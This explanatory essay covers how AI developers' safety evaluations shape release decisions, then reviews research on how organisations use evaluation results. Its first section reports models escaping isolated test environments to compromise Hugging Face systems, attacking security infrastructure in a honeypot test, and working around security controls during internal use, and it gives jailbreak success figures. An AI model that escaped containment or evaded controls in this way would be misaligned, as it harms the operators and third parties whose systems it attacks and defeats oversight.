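# When safety evaluation results change AI developers' release decisions

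## How does a safety evaluation reach a release decision?

A safety evaluation is a structured test or expert assessment of whether an AI model can cause, or tends to cause, serious harm. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these evaluations during training and again before release. A release decision is the developer's choice of whether and when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. This includes making the model available to the developer's own staff. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access.

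The developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outside bodies contribute evidence, and governments have begun to add legal duties to the process. For a test result to stop a release, someone still has to write it up and judge how much it matters, and an executive has to act on it.

### What the tests measure

Many evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do by itself or in the hands of someone who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company posted two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, gives an example. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score may only mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript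 engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

Evaluations of unsafe behaviour test whether a model that can break into a computer tries to do so without being asked. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a "honeypot" test, which gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's launch page for Astra put Sol's rate at 48% in what appears to be the same test, so the contrast between the models is more reliable than Sol's exact rate. Since 9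 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, has included a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Other tests try to get past a model's safeguards, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it was trained to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can also measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could still jailbreak every model it tested, but doing so took 40 times longer than two years before, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

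### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams do most safety evaluation. They have the earliest and fullest access to a model, including versions the public will never see. Outsiders can find it hard even to establish who these teams are. In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that in July it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI's position was that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

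Developers also bring in third-party evaluators, under contract or by invitation. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that both would work inside the company, along with the research groups Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

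Some governments have institutes that test AI models. UK AISI has access to leading models before release, which it says enables it to support companies' safety decisions. In 2024, it and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Neither institute's results served as a licence to release the model. UK AISI says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. The trade association techUK (2024) described it as an early-warning service and not a regulator.

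Academics, security researchers, rival firms and hobbyists also test models without being invited by the developer. Most of them have to wait until a model is on sale, but anyone can download and test an open-weight model without permission. In 2026, UK AISI ran hacking tests on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. Findings that arrive after release can't affect the first decision about a model, but they can affect the next one.

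### Frameworks and thresholds

A developer whose model scores 100% on ExploitBench still has to decide what to do next. Many large developers try to make such decisions in advance in a safety framework, a published policy that ties test results to safeguards or limits. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve defined capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

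A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Developers mostly define these thresholds by what a model could do in the world. One of Anthropic's, in the version METR compared, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice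 meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat itself. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

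Developers cannot safely stage the harmful event itself as a test, so they rely on proxies. Before testing, OpenAI chooses scores on automated tests that it calls indicative thresholds. A model that reaches one may have crossed the capability threshold, so staff weigh the score against other evidence, including the quality of the test. They can also act before they are sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical.

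Developers also rewrite their frameworks, sometimes under commercial pressure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 because of Astra and the Hugging Face break-in.

### From test to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in the April 2025 version of its framework. The procedure covers every frontier model the company plans to release, powerful new agents that only its staff will use, and major changes to an existing model, such as releasing its weights. Staff run the automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.

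The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, or find that it has not and recommend nothing further. It can instead ask for a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive study that may involve expert attacks on the model, laboratory work or a third-party evaluator.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways this release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. It aims to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

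All of this is advice to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the decision. Leadership can reject a recommendation, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group at all; OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI commits not to release a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company still judges what is acceptable.

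The public usually gets the results at the end, in the system card. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found in each area and why it decided to release, except for details it needs to withhold to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, although employees can ask for a summary of it. Readers may therefore learn that OpenAI released a model despite a bad test result without learning whether the advisers objected.

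### Testing with and without safeguards

Readers need to know which version of a model the testers used before they can interpret a figure in its system card. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release. To assess what an ordinary user would encounter, testers need the exact model and safeguards that users receive.

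Either figure can mislead on its own. A reader who sees only the results without safeguards may think any customer can get the dangerous help. For example, OpenAI ran the honeypot test without cyber safeguards and cautions that the 56% does not describe normal use. Its results for Astra on the 20 recent V8 flaws reflect the access users get through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and not the default product.

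Test results from a model with its safeguards on show only that the safeguards held against particular testers for a particular time. They don't show what the model could do if somebody found a new jailbreak or stole it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards on, and said it would instead assess each safeguard separately.

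Many published results cover only some of a product's safeguards. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's Astra system card, for example, measure the model's own refusals without the separate classifiers that also screen requests in the released product. OpenAI notes in the card that the tests cover only one layer of its defences, so they probably understate how hard the whole system is to break.

Testing models with reduced safeguards has its own dangers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that compromised Hugging Face were running this way so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking ability.

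### The range of release decisions

A developer can face this decision more than once for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. There are six broad options at each stage, and several can be combined. They can also be hard to tell apart, since a delay with no new date may turn out to be a cancellation.

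- Cancel the release. Meta, in the framework that METR compared, undertakes to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk.
- Delay it. OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened and tested the model's protections.
- Restrict access. The same company planned a broad release of Astra but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers at first, a step that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered.
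- Add safeguards. Astra came with monitors that can halt a task when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. They have a price: OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and Constantin put the computing overhead of its new internal monitoring at about 20%.
- Limit internal use. OpenAI paused its own staff's use of a model built for long tasks after incidents in which the model worked around security controls. With Astra it required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and then began with a period of restricted use.
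- Release the model unchanged. This is the ordinary outcome when the tests show nothing alarming. A developer can also choose it after a worrying result, if its leadership doubts the test or accepts the risk.

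## What counts as using an evaluation?

When a developer releases a model unchanged after a worrying test, outsiders may not be able to tell whether its leaders ignored the result or studied it closely and decided to go ahead anyway. Researchers in programme evaluation, which assesses schools, health services and other public programmes, have worked on this problem since the early 1970s. Most of their terms fit AI well enough, although they come from studies of governments and school districts rather than companies competing to launch products.

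### Where the types come from

People have long complained that evaluations go unused. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) describes a nineteenth-century survey of Boston pupils that ended after two years because nobody used the results. In 1965 the US Congress began requiring school districts to evaluate the programmes they ran with certain federal funds. Many of the reports met the legal requirement but went unused. By 1972 Carol Weiss, whose work shaped the field for decades, was calling for research into why non-use was so much more common than use.

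Robert Rich drew the basic distinction between instrumental and conceptual use in 1977, after studying how US federal officials used social science data. Use was instrumental when officials could document the specific way they had used a finding to make a decision or solve a problem. It was conceptual when a finding influenced how they thought about an issue but they could not point to a particular action. A developer uses a test instrumentally if the result leads it to add a filter, and conceptually if the result only convinces the company's leaders that hacking is a bigger worry than they had assumed.

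Weiss argued in the same year that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, a former head of research at the Massachusetts education department, singles out this line and thinks such conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, and much harder to observe. Weiss called the process enlightenment but did not assume that it made policy wiser. The ideas that reach officials this way may be oversimplified or wrong, and *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) notes that Weiss suggested calling this "endarkenment".

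In a 1979 paper, Weiss listed the conditions that must be met for commissioned research to directly settle a decision, according to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be relevant to the choice, clear, well supported, and available while people are still deciding. The decision-makers must understand the findings, and the findings must not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss thought research settled decisions this way occasionally, mostly "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

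AI release decisions meet the first few conditions better than most public policy decisions do. Each concerns a particular model, a chief executive or other leader makes it, and a safety framework often sets out what the company needs to know. The later conditions are harder to meet, because test results are often ambiguous or late, and bad results threaten revenue.

Karin Knorr added symbolic use in 1977 and described two forms of it. In one, officials announce an evaluation to signal that something is being done about a problem, while they postpone or avoid the action the problem calls for. A developer would be doing this if it announced an outside review of a model's hacking ability and left the model on sale without safeguards in the meantime. In the other form, which Knorr considered more common, officials publicly cite data to support a decision they made on a different basis. A developer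 would be doing this if it delayed a launch because it was short of computing power but gave a safety test as the reason.

A later idea, process use, covers changes in people or organisations that come from taking part in an evaluation, whatever it finds. For example, staff may notice a fault in their project while agreeing on what to measure, before anyone has collected data. Michael Quinn Patton, an evaluator who made a career of studying how evaluations are used, named the idea in 1994. When he asked people what they had done with an evaluation's findings, they had often told him that going through the process mattered more.

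Alkin and King warn against treating process use as one more type on the same list, because the term refers to where a change came from, and the change can still be a decision or a new way of thinking. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in, which is close to an AI example because the break-in happened during testing but was not itself a test result.

Researchers have since added imposed use, in which a funder, regulator or law requires someone to act on a result.

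### One report used in three ways

Donald Pelz reviewed this work in 1978 and offered a way to classify cases, though he did not think the boundaries were sharp. If evidence persuades a decision-maker to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the decision-maker has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens their belief in that choice, the use is conceptual. If the evidence helps the decision-maker justify the choice to someone else, such as a legislative committee, the use is symbolic.

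Larch, a hypothetical developer, is about to release a model. Its testers report that the model gives novices real help in making a known toxin, and that a filter on biology questions blocks nearly all of that help. Larch releases the model with the filter on.

In the first version of the story, Larch plans to launch without the filter because it also blocks some harmless questions from students. The executives make instrumental use of the report when they read it, argue about it and decide to switch the filter on.

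In the second version, they had decided on the filter two months earlier. The report makes them more confident in that decision, and they start to think of biology filters as a normal part of a launch. Nothing about this release changes, so the use is conceptual.

In the third case, they also chose the filter two months earlier, but only because a large customer insisted on it. None of them reads the report until a parliamentary committee asks how Larch protects the public. The chief executive then makes symbolic use of the report by citing it as the reason for the filter.

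The public sees the same report, filter and launch in all three versions. An outsider can tell the first version from the other two only by knowing what Larch intended before the report arrived. Telling the second from the third is harder, because it depends on what the executives believed. The types can also overlap. If the executives in the second version also took the report to the committee, they would have used it both conceptually and symbolically.

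### Why organisations collect results they don't need

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March offered an explanation for why the third version might be common. They wrote that organisations "ask for reports and do not read them." Sometimes the information arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. If organisations gathered information only to make better decisions, they would collect what was relevant, read it before deciding and finish with it before asking for more.

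Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) goes through the mundane reasons Feldman and March gave. People can absorb only so much information, those who collect it are often not those who need it, and decision-makers try to cover every outcome in advance because they expect others to judge them with hindsight. Feldman and March also thought there was a subtler reason. Modern organisations greatly value rational decision-making, and a thick file of evidence is a visible sign of it. The file reassures superiors and outsiders that the decision was sound, whether or not anyone relied on its contents.

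Publishing safety evaluations in a long system card can make a developer look careful even if its leaders chose the launch date before the tests began. But results that don't change a release decision can still be useful. Feldman and March described information that organisations collect to watch for problems, which matters only when something needs correcting. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are like this, so a test that finds a model harmless has served its purpose even if the launch goes ahead as planned.

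Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, built on this argument and proposed signs that an outsider could look for. When an organisation uses research instrumentally, its decision-makers follow the findings closely, their work needs determine what is researched, and they care little whether outsiders notice. An organisation that wants research to make it look competent publicises its use of research widely, but its researchers and decision-makers have little contact. One that wants to win a particular argument publicises the findings that support its side.

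These signs are only a rough guide. Boswell tested them on only one case, the European Commission's research on migration, chosen partly because symbolic use seemed likely there. Wide publicity is also weaker evidence of symbolic use for AI developers than for a government department, because some developers have promised to publish results for every major release, whatever their motives. Selective publication is more suspicious. If a developer publishes its cybersecurity results for three models in a row and omits them for the fourth, readers have good reason to ask why.

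### Rejecting a result without misusing it

How often evaluations seem to matter depends on how strictly one defines use. The loosest definition, reported in Cousins and Leithwood's *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* (1986), only requires that someone mentally process the results. King and Pechman's definition, which appears in *Intended Use of Findings*, requires "intentional and serious consideration" by a person with the potential to act, even if no action follows. By this definition, executives who seriously consider an evaluation's warning and release the model anyway have used the evaluation.

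In 1987, Weiss and Patton debated what counts as using an evaluation. Weiss looked for cases in which an evaluation was the only or overriding basis for a decision, and found few. Patton accepted looser kinds of influence and found many. Marvin Alkin, who compiled the debate into a book, thought they had different programmes in mind. Weiss had mostly evaluated large national programmes with many interested parties, and Patton smaller local ones, where a few people could agree on modest changes. Release decisions can involve both choices that affect many parties and modest changes that a few people can agree on. Someone who counts only cancelled launches will probably find less use of safety evaluations than someone who also counts adjusted filters.

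In *MISUSE*, Patton presents Alkin's view that use and non-use describe how much people draw on an evaluation, while misuse describes how they draw on it. People misuse an evaluation when they change its findings, quote it selectively or knowingly rely on a bad one. Deliberately ignoring a good evaluation can also be misuse, but Alkin called ignoring a bad one "highly laudatory".

Patton calls it "justified nonuse" when people set aside an evaluation because the evidence is weak, the report is late or the evaluator did poor work. In political nonuse, people ignore findings that conflict with what they already want or believe. The same act can fall into either category. An administrator who suppresses several negative reports appears to be misusing them, but may be acting responsibly if their data were invalid.

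A developer can also accept that a test was sound and still decide not to act on the result. Its leaders might conclude that a model's hacking skills will help defenders more than attackers, or that older models already give the same help. They may be wrong, but they have still used the result properly if they weighed it and can give reasons that address it. When a developer dismisses a worrying result on the grounds that the test was flawed, it helps to know whether the developer criticised the test before seeing the score, and whether it has relied on reassuring results from the same test.

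Writers on evaluation disagree about whether symbolic use is misuse. Alkin considered it misuse to commission an evaluation purely for publicity or to delay action. The National Research Council is more forgiving of policy makers who cite evidence for views they already hold, because this makes it harder for their opponents to ignore the evidence or leave it unchallenged. Similarly, an AI company that publishes test results mainly to look responsible still gives its critics figures they can cite against it.

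### A test for whether a result changed a decision

Alkin and King's *Definitions of Evaluation Use and Misuse, Evaluation Influence, and Factors Affecting Use* (2017) lists what a full definition of use has to specify: what prompted the use, who the user was, how they used the information, which part of the programme it concerned, and for what purpose. Outsiders rarely know who inside an AI company relied on a result or why, but they can often find out enough to answer four simpler questions.

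1. What did the developer plan before it had the result? A launch date promised to customers, a leaked schedule or an email that emerges in a lawsuit can establish this. A safety framework also helps if it stated in advance what a given result would lead to. A plan that the developer first describes after the event is worth much less.
2. What was the result, and when did the decision-makers get it? The system card is the usual source for the result, and a report that a third-party evaluator publishes independently is better. Neither may give the date on which leadership saw it. Outside evaluators also often test a snapshot, a saved version of the model from during training, and not the final configuration that users receive.
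3. What did the developer do afterwards? This is usually the easiest question. Release dates and access terms are public, and researchers can probe a new filter themselves. Limits on a company's internal use of a model are harder to confirm, and the evidence is often only the company's word or what employees tell reporters.
4. What else could explain the change? A shortage of computing power, a rival's launch, an ordinary software fault, a customer's demand or a government order can all alter a release. News coverage from the time may reveal these. It also helps if the change fits the finding. A biology filter that appears days after a bad biology result is easier to attribute to that result than a general delay is. If the developer put the same filter on another model that had passed the test, the result was probably not the reason.

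The case for instrumental use is strong when there is good evidence on all four questions. If only the second and third have answers, we know only that a change came after a result. Larch passes in the first version of its story but fails at the first question in the other two, because the filter was already planned.

This strict test will miss some real influence. A change in thinking may not affect a decision until several models later. Davis and Salasin argued in 1975 that people overlooked a good deal of use because they expected too much of it too soon. The test also excludes a reassuring result that allowed a launch to proceed, even if a bad result would have stopped it. The best evidence that it would have is a commitment the developer made in advance, along with an earlier occasion when it got a bad result and kept such a commitment.

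A developer's own account is useful evidence of what it tested, what it found and what it did next, since outsiders can check some of this and false statements carry legal and reputational risks. It is much weaker evidence of why the company acted. The National Research Council concludes that people who use research probably can't draw sharp distinctions when they explain how they used it, and that several people usually share in a decision. For example, one executive may have voted for a delay because of a test result and another because the product was slow.

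The company also has an interest in the answer. Larch's chief executive would tell the committee the same thing in the first version, where it is true, and in the third, where it is false. An admission that damages the company, such as admitting that it launched despite its own testers' objections, deserves more trust. So do accounts from former employees or outside evaluators, although they may have grievances or may want to protect their contracts. Messages that executives wrote to each other before the decision would be better evidence than any of these, but the public seldom sees them without a leak or a lawsuit.

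## What has research found about when evaluations are used?

Researchers who study the use of evaluations, like an outsider looking at Larch, can see the report and the decision but not whether one led to the other. For most of the past fifty years, they have tried to find out by asking the people involved. More recently, a few economists have run experiments or checked years later what governments did with evaluation results.

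### Twelve factors that may affect use

Much of this work starts from *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, which Bradley Cousins and Kenneth Leithwood published in 1986. They collected all the empirical studies on the subject that they knew of from 1971 to 1985, 65 in total. The studies covered education, mental health and social services, and their participants ranged from primary school teachers to congressional staff.

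The two reviewers grouped everything researchers had tried to link with use into twelve factors. Six describe the evaluation, and six describe its users and the setting where they make decisions.

| Factor | What it covers | How it related to use |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluation** | | |
| Evaluation quality | Rigour and sophistication of the methods, and the general approach | Better quality usually went with more use, but some studies found that sophisticated methods went with less |
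| Credibility | Whether users find the evaluator and the criteria believable | More credible, more use |
| Relevance | Fit with what decision-makers need to know | More relevant, more use |
| Communication quality | Clarity, style and reach of the reporting | Continuing contact went with more use; the style of the report made no consistent difference |
| Findings | Whether the results are positive, expected and practical | Expected and practical results got more use |
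| Timeliness | Whether results arrive in time for the decision | Timely results got more use |
| **The users and setting** | | |
| Information needs | How much users feel they need information, and what kind | Greater need went with more use; audiences with different needs went with less |
| Decision characteristics | Subject, importance and stage of the decision | Varied by subject; more use early in the process |
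| Political climate | Rivalries, budget fights and dependence on outside funders | Threats and rivalries usually went with less use; funders' requirements went with more |
| Competing information | Users' own experience, colleagues' advice and other data | More competing information, less use |
| Personal characteristics | Users' role, experience and leadership | Mixed; skill and initiative went with more use |
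| Commitment and receptiveness | Users' attitude to evaluation and their involvement in it | More committed users, more use |

The row on findings is the most relevant to bad news. Nine studies reported that people used results that matched their expectations, and tended to ignore results that didn't and rely on other information instead. Only two found that people used surprising results more.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. Five studies found that evaluations with better methods were used more, and three found that evaluations with more sophisticated methods were used less. Two studies found both, depending on which aspect of the methods they measured. In a survey, 260 teachers were more likely to base teaching decisions on simple tests written by teachers than on more sophisticated ones.

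Researchers also got conflicting results on whether evaluations are used more when the evaluator works inside the organisation. Four studies found that internal evaluators' work was used more, while three, including one of those four, found no difference. None found that external evaluators' work was used more.

### What the ranking of factors measures

Many of the 65 studies did not publish enough detail for anyone to calculate how strongly a factor affected use. Cousins and Leithwood therefore devised a cruder measure, the "prevalence of relationship index". For each factor, they counted the studies that had examined it, the separate results those studies gave (which they called reports), and the results that showed a relationship with use. The index is:

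(studies ÷ reports) × observed relationships

Twenty-six studies gave 66 reports on whether an evaluation's quality was related to its use in decisions, and 49 of these reports showed a relationship. The index for quality is therefore 26/66 × 49 = 19.3, the highest of the twelve factors. Seven studies gave eight reports on timeliness, and six showed a relationship, so its index is 7/8 × 6 = 5.3. Timeliness ranks tenth for use in decisions and last when the index covers every type of use.

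Quality scores almost four times as high as timeliness because almost four times as many studies looked at it. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the number of studies by the share of reports that found a relationship, and that share is 74% for quality and 75% for timeliness. The lower score for timeliness therefore doesn't show that late reports do little harm. Cousins and Leithwood listed timeliness among the factors that needed more research.

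Every report on decisions found a relationship for political climate, competing information and information needs, but these shares of 100% are probably too high, because case studies often leave out factors that turned out not to matter. Credibility scored lowest on both the share and the index, with a relationship in only 7 of 17 reports.

The index also doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. A study that found sophisticated methods put users off raised the score for quality just as much as a study that found the opposite. The high score therefore shows that researchers often found some connection between quality and use, but not that better evaluations reliably have more influence.

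Most of the underlying studies were weak. In 35 of the 65, researchers asked people about past evaluations, so the findings depended on memory. Another 21 were simulations, in which participants read invented reports and filled in rating forms. Many of the simulations treated agreement with the evaluator's recommendations as a sign of use. Cousins and Leithwood objected that someone can learn a great deal from an evaluation and still reject its recommendations. Only nine studies followed an evaluation as it happened, and these generally ended too soon to show what effect the evaluation's results had.

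### What later reviews added

Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues (2009), in *Research on evaluation use*, applied the same framework to 41 studies from 1986 to 2005 that met a minimum standard. They added the evaluator's competence to the factors about the evaluation, and added a third category, stakeholder involvement, which covers how people with an interest in the evaluation take part in carrying it out. They concluded that contact between evaluators and their clients is critical to meaningful use.

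This is plausible and fits the 1986 finding on commitment, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because managers who already intend to act on an evaluation may be more willing to sit through meetings about it. Daigneault mapped the quantitative studies of participation and use and found that they were only a minority of the many studies on the subject.

Searle, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Evaluation Use*, reviewed 47 studies published since 2009 and sorted the influences on evaluation use into five groups: resources, the stakeholders, the evaluation, the evaluators, and the social and political environment. Researchers in 1986 would have recognized all of these except resources. The field has become better at listing factors that might affect use than at predicting which ones will. King and Alkin, in *The Centrality of Use*, looked back on the first fifty years of this research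 and judged that even the most detailed theory of use did not yet meet their criteria for a good descriptive theory.

### Eleven Swiss evaluations

One reason for the lack of progress may be that a factor can be decisive in one situation and irrelevant in another. *Exploring the Necessary Conditions for Evaluation Use in Program Change* (Ledermann, 2012) tested this idea on 11 evaluations of projects funded by the Swiss government's aid agency. Outside consultants carried out the evaluations, usually towards the end of a funding cycle, to help an official at head office decide whether and how to continue the project.

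Ledermann counted an evaluation as used only if the official said it had led them to decide on a substantial change, such as ending part of the project or replacing a local partner, and a document recorded the decision. Six of the eleven evaluations met this definition.

Ledermann then compared the cases on four conditions: whether the official already knew of problems that required a change, whether there was serious conflict over the project, whether the evaluation told the official anything new, and whether the official thought it was good. None of the four was present in all six cases where the official acted on the evaluation. Officials who already knew that something had to change acted on four evaluations out of five. The others acted on only two out of six, and both of those evaluations told them something new and were ones they thought were good.

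In one of those two cases, the consultants, two logistics specialists, reported that an emergency medicine programme lacked consumable supplies, even in the town used as its model site. This greatly surprised the official, who considered the consultants highly competent and added a supply component to the programme.

Another official replaced a local organisation after an evaluation whose quality the official had rated rather poorly. The official told Ledermann several times that they did not much care about the quality, because the report confirmed what they already believed. This fits the "truth test" that Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas described in 1980. They found that people consider a study useful if it agrees with what they already think or if they judge it to be good research, so a study that contradicts their views has to be better research for them to find it useful.

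The quality that mattered was quality as users judged it. Professional evaluators assessed the same Swiss evaluations for a separate project and rated many of them rather poor, often much lower than the officials had. Their ratings did not help explain which evaluations led to change. This may explain some of the confusion in earlier work, since Johnson and colleagues had found methodological rigour to be one of the less important factors. *Does evaluation quality enhance evaluation use?* (2021) notes that most research on the question relies on users' opinions of quality rather than an outside assessment.

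Two of the cases show how much the count of used evaluations depends on which decision a researcher examines. In one, an official decided to end a project because the evaluation had found several deficiencies, but superiors overruled the decision for political reasons. Ledermann counted this as use because the official had made the decision. In the other, the official accepted the report's criticism but had already decided to end the project, so Ledermann did not count it. If a developer's safety staff used an evaluation to persuade a product manager to delay a launch and the chief executive overruled them both, the evaluation would count as used under the approach in the first case, even though the model was released on schedule.

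Eleven cases from one agency can't establish a general rule, and each combination of conditions is based on two to four of them. The officials had also commissioned the evaluations they were rating, which gave them a reason to rate those evaluations favourably. Still, the study gives reason to doubt any general claim that a single factor, such as rigour or novelty, determines whether people act.

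### What cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) depended much less on opinion because it checked what US cities actually sent to their residents. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler version, and compared how many paid within three months.

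City staff were in an unusually good position to act on the results. New wording cost very little, they had helped write it, and they had dealt with most legal and political objections before the trial began. After the trial, they received a short, non-technical report and a presentation.

Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year contacting the departments involved to ask what they had sent since the trial and to request current copies. They got answers for all 73 trials. Cities had adopted a tested version in 20 (27%). In 78% of the trials, at least one new version had done better than the control, and in 45% the improvement was statistically significant.

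How well the new version had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted it in 25% of trials where it had done worse than the control, 25% where it had done better but not significantly so, and 30% where it had done significantly better. The size of the effect may have mattered more, as adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. With only 73 trials, the study was too small to show whether that difference was real or due to chance. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, to predict the results, and on average they expected a larger difference, from 13% to 49%.

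Cities adopted the new version more often when they had already been sending that kind of letter or email before the trial. They did so in 14 of 21 such cases (67%), compared with 6 of 52 (12%) when the trial had introduced a new communication. This gap was 55 percentage points, while the forecasters had expected 11. It remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and when they allowed for other differences such as effect size and staff turnover.

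Their main explanation is organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, and only needs to change the text. If the letter is new, someone has to arrange to send it again, and after most trials of new communications, the city sent nothing.

Of the 15 staff who mentioned the results, 14 recalled them correctly years later. When the researchers asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful versions, one of the main answers was for decision-makers to make it a priority. Stronger evidence and simple reminders ranked lowest. The researchers estimate that cities got only a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting every effective version.

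The gap between old and new communications may not be causal, because nobody randomly assigned cities to one or the other. For example, officials may have believed more strongly in the letters they were already sending. But Michael Kremer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 among 41 innovations funded by the US government's aid agency. Those that used existing distribution channels were more likely to reach many people.

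### Mayors who heard the evidence

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used random assignment to test whether research findings change policy. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which was holding a convention for mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters and the studies showing that they work, and handed out a printed summary.

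Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, the average increase across all invited municipalities was about four points.

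This is good evidence that information can change what a government does, because invitations were assigned at random. It is less clear which part of the session had the effect. The researchers acknowledge that some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters existed, or been prompted to think about unpaid taxes, and that a recommendation alone might have worked as well. The policy was also cheap, easy to carry out and likely to bring in money.

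DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had a larger effect on municipalities that were already sending taxpayers a communication. This would fit their earlier findings in US cities, although they note that another model could also explain the pattern.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, reacted to studies of early childhood programmes. The officials first guessed how much such a programme would raise children's test scores in their own area. They could then trade some of their prize-draw tickets for the result of a real study. On average they traded tickets worth about $36, and they traded more for larger studies. Most moved their estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not change them.

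The Brazilian officials showed little sign of favouring results that agreed with their earlier views, whereas people in the nine older studies tended to ignore unexpected findings. One possible reason for the difference is that the officials had nothing at stake. They were judging somebody else's programme, in private, on a tablet, while many of the people in the older studies were reading evaluations of programmes they ran themselves.

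### What carries over to AI developers

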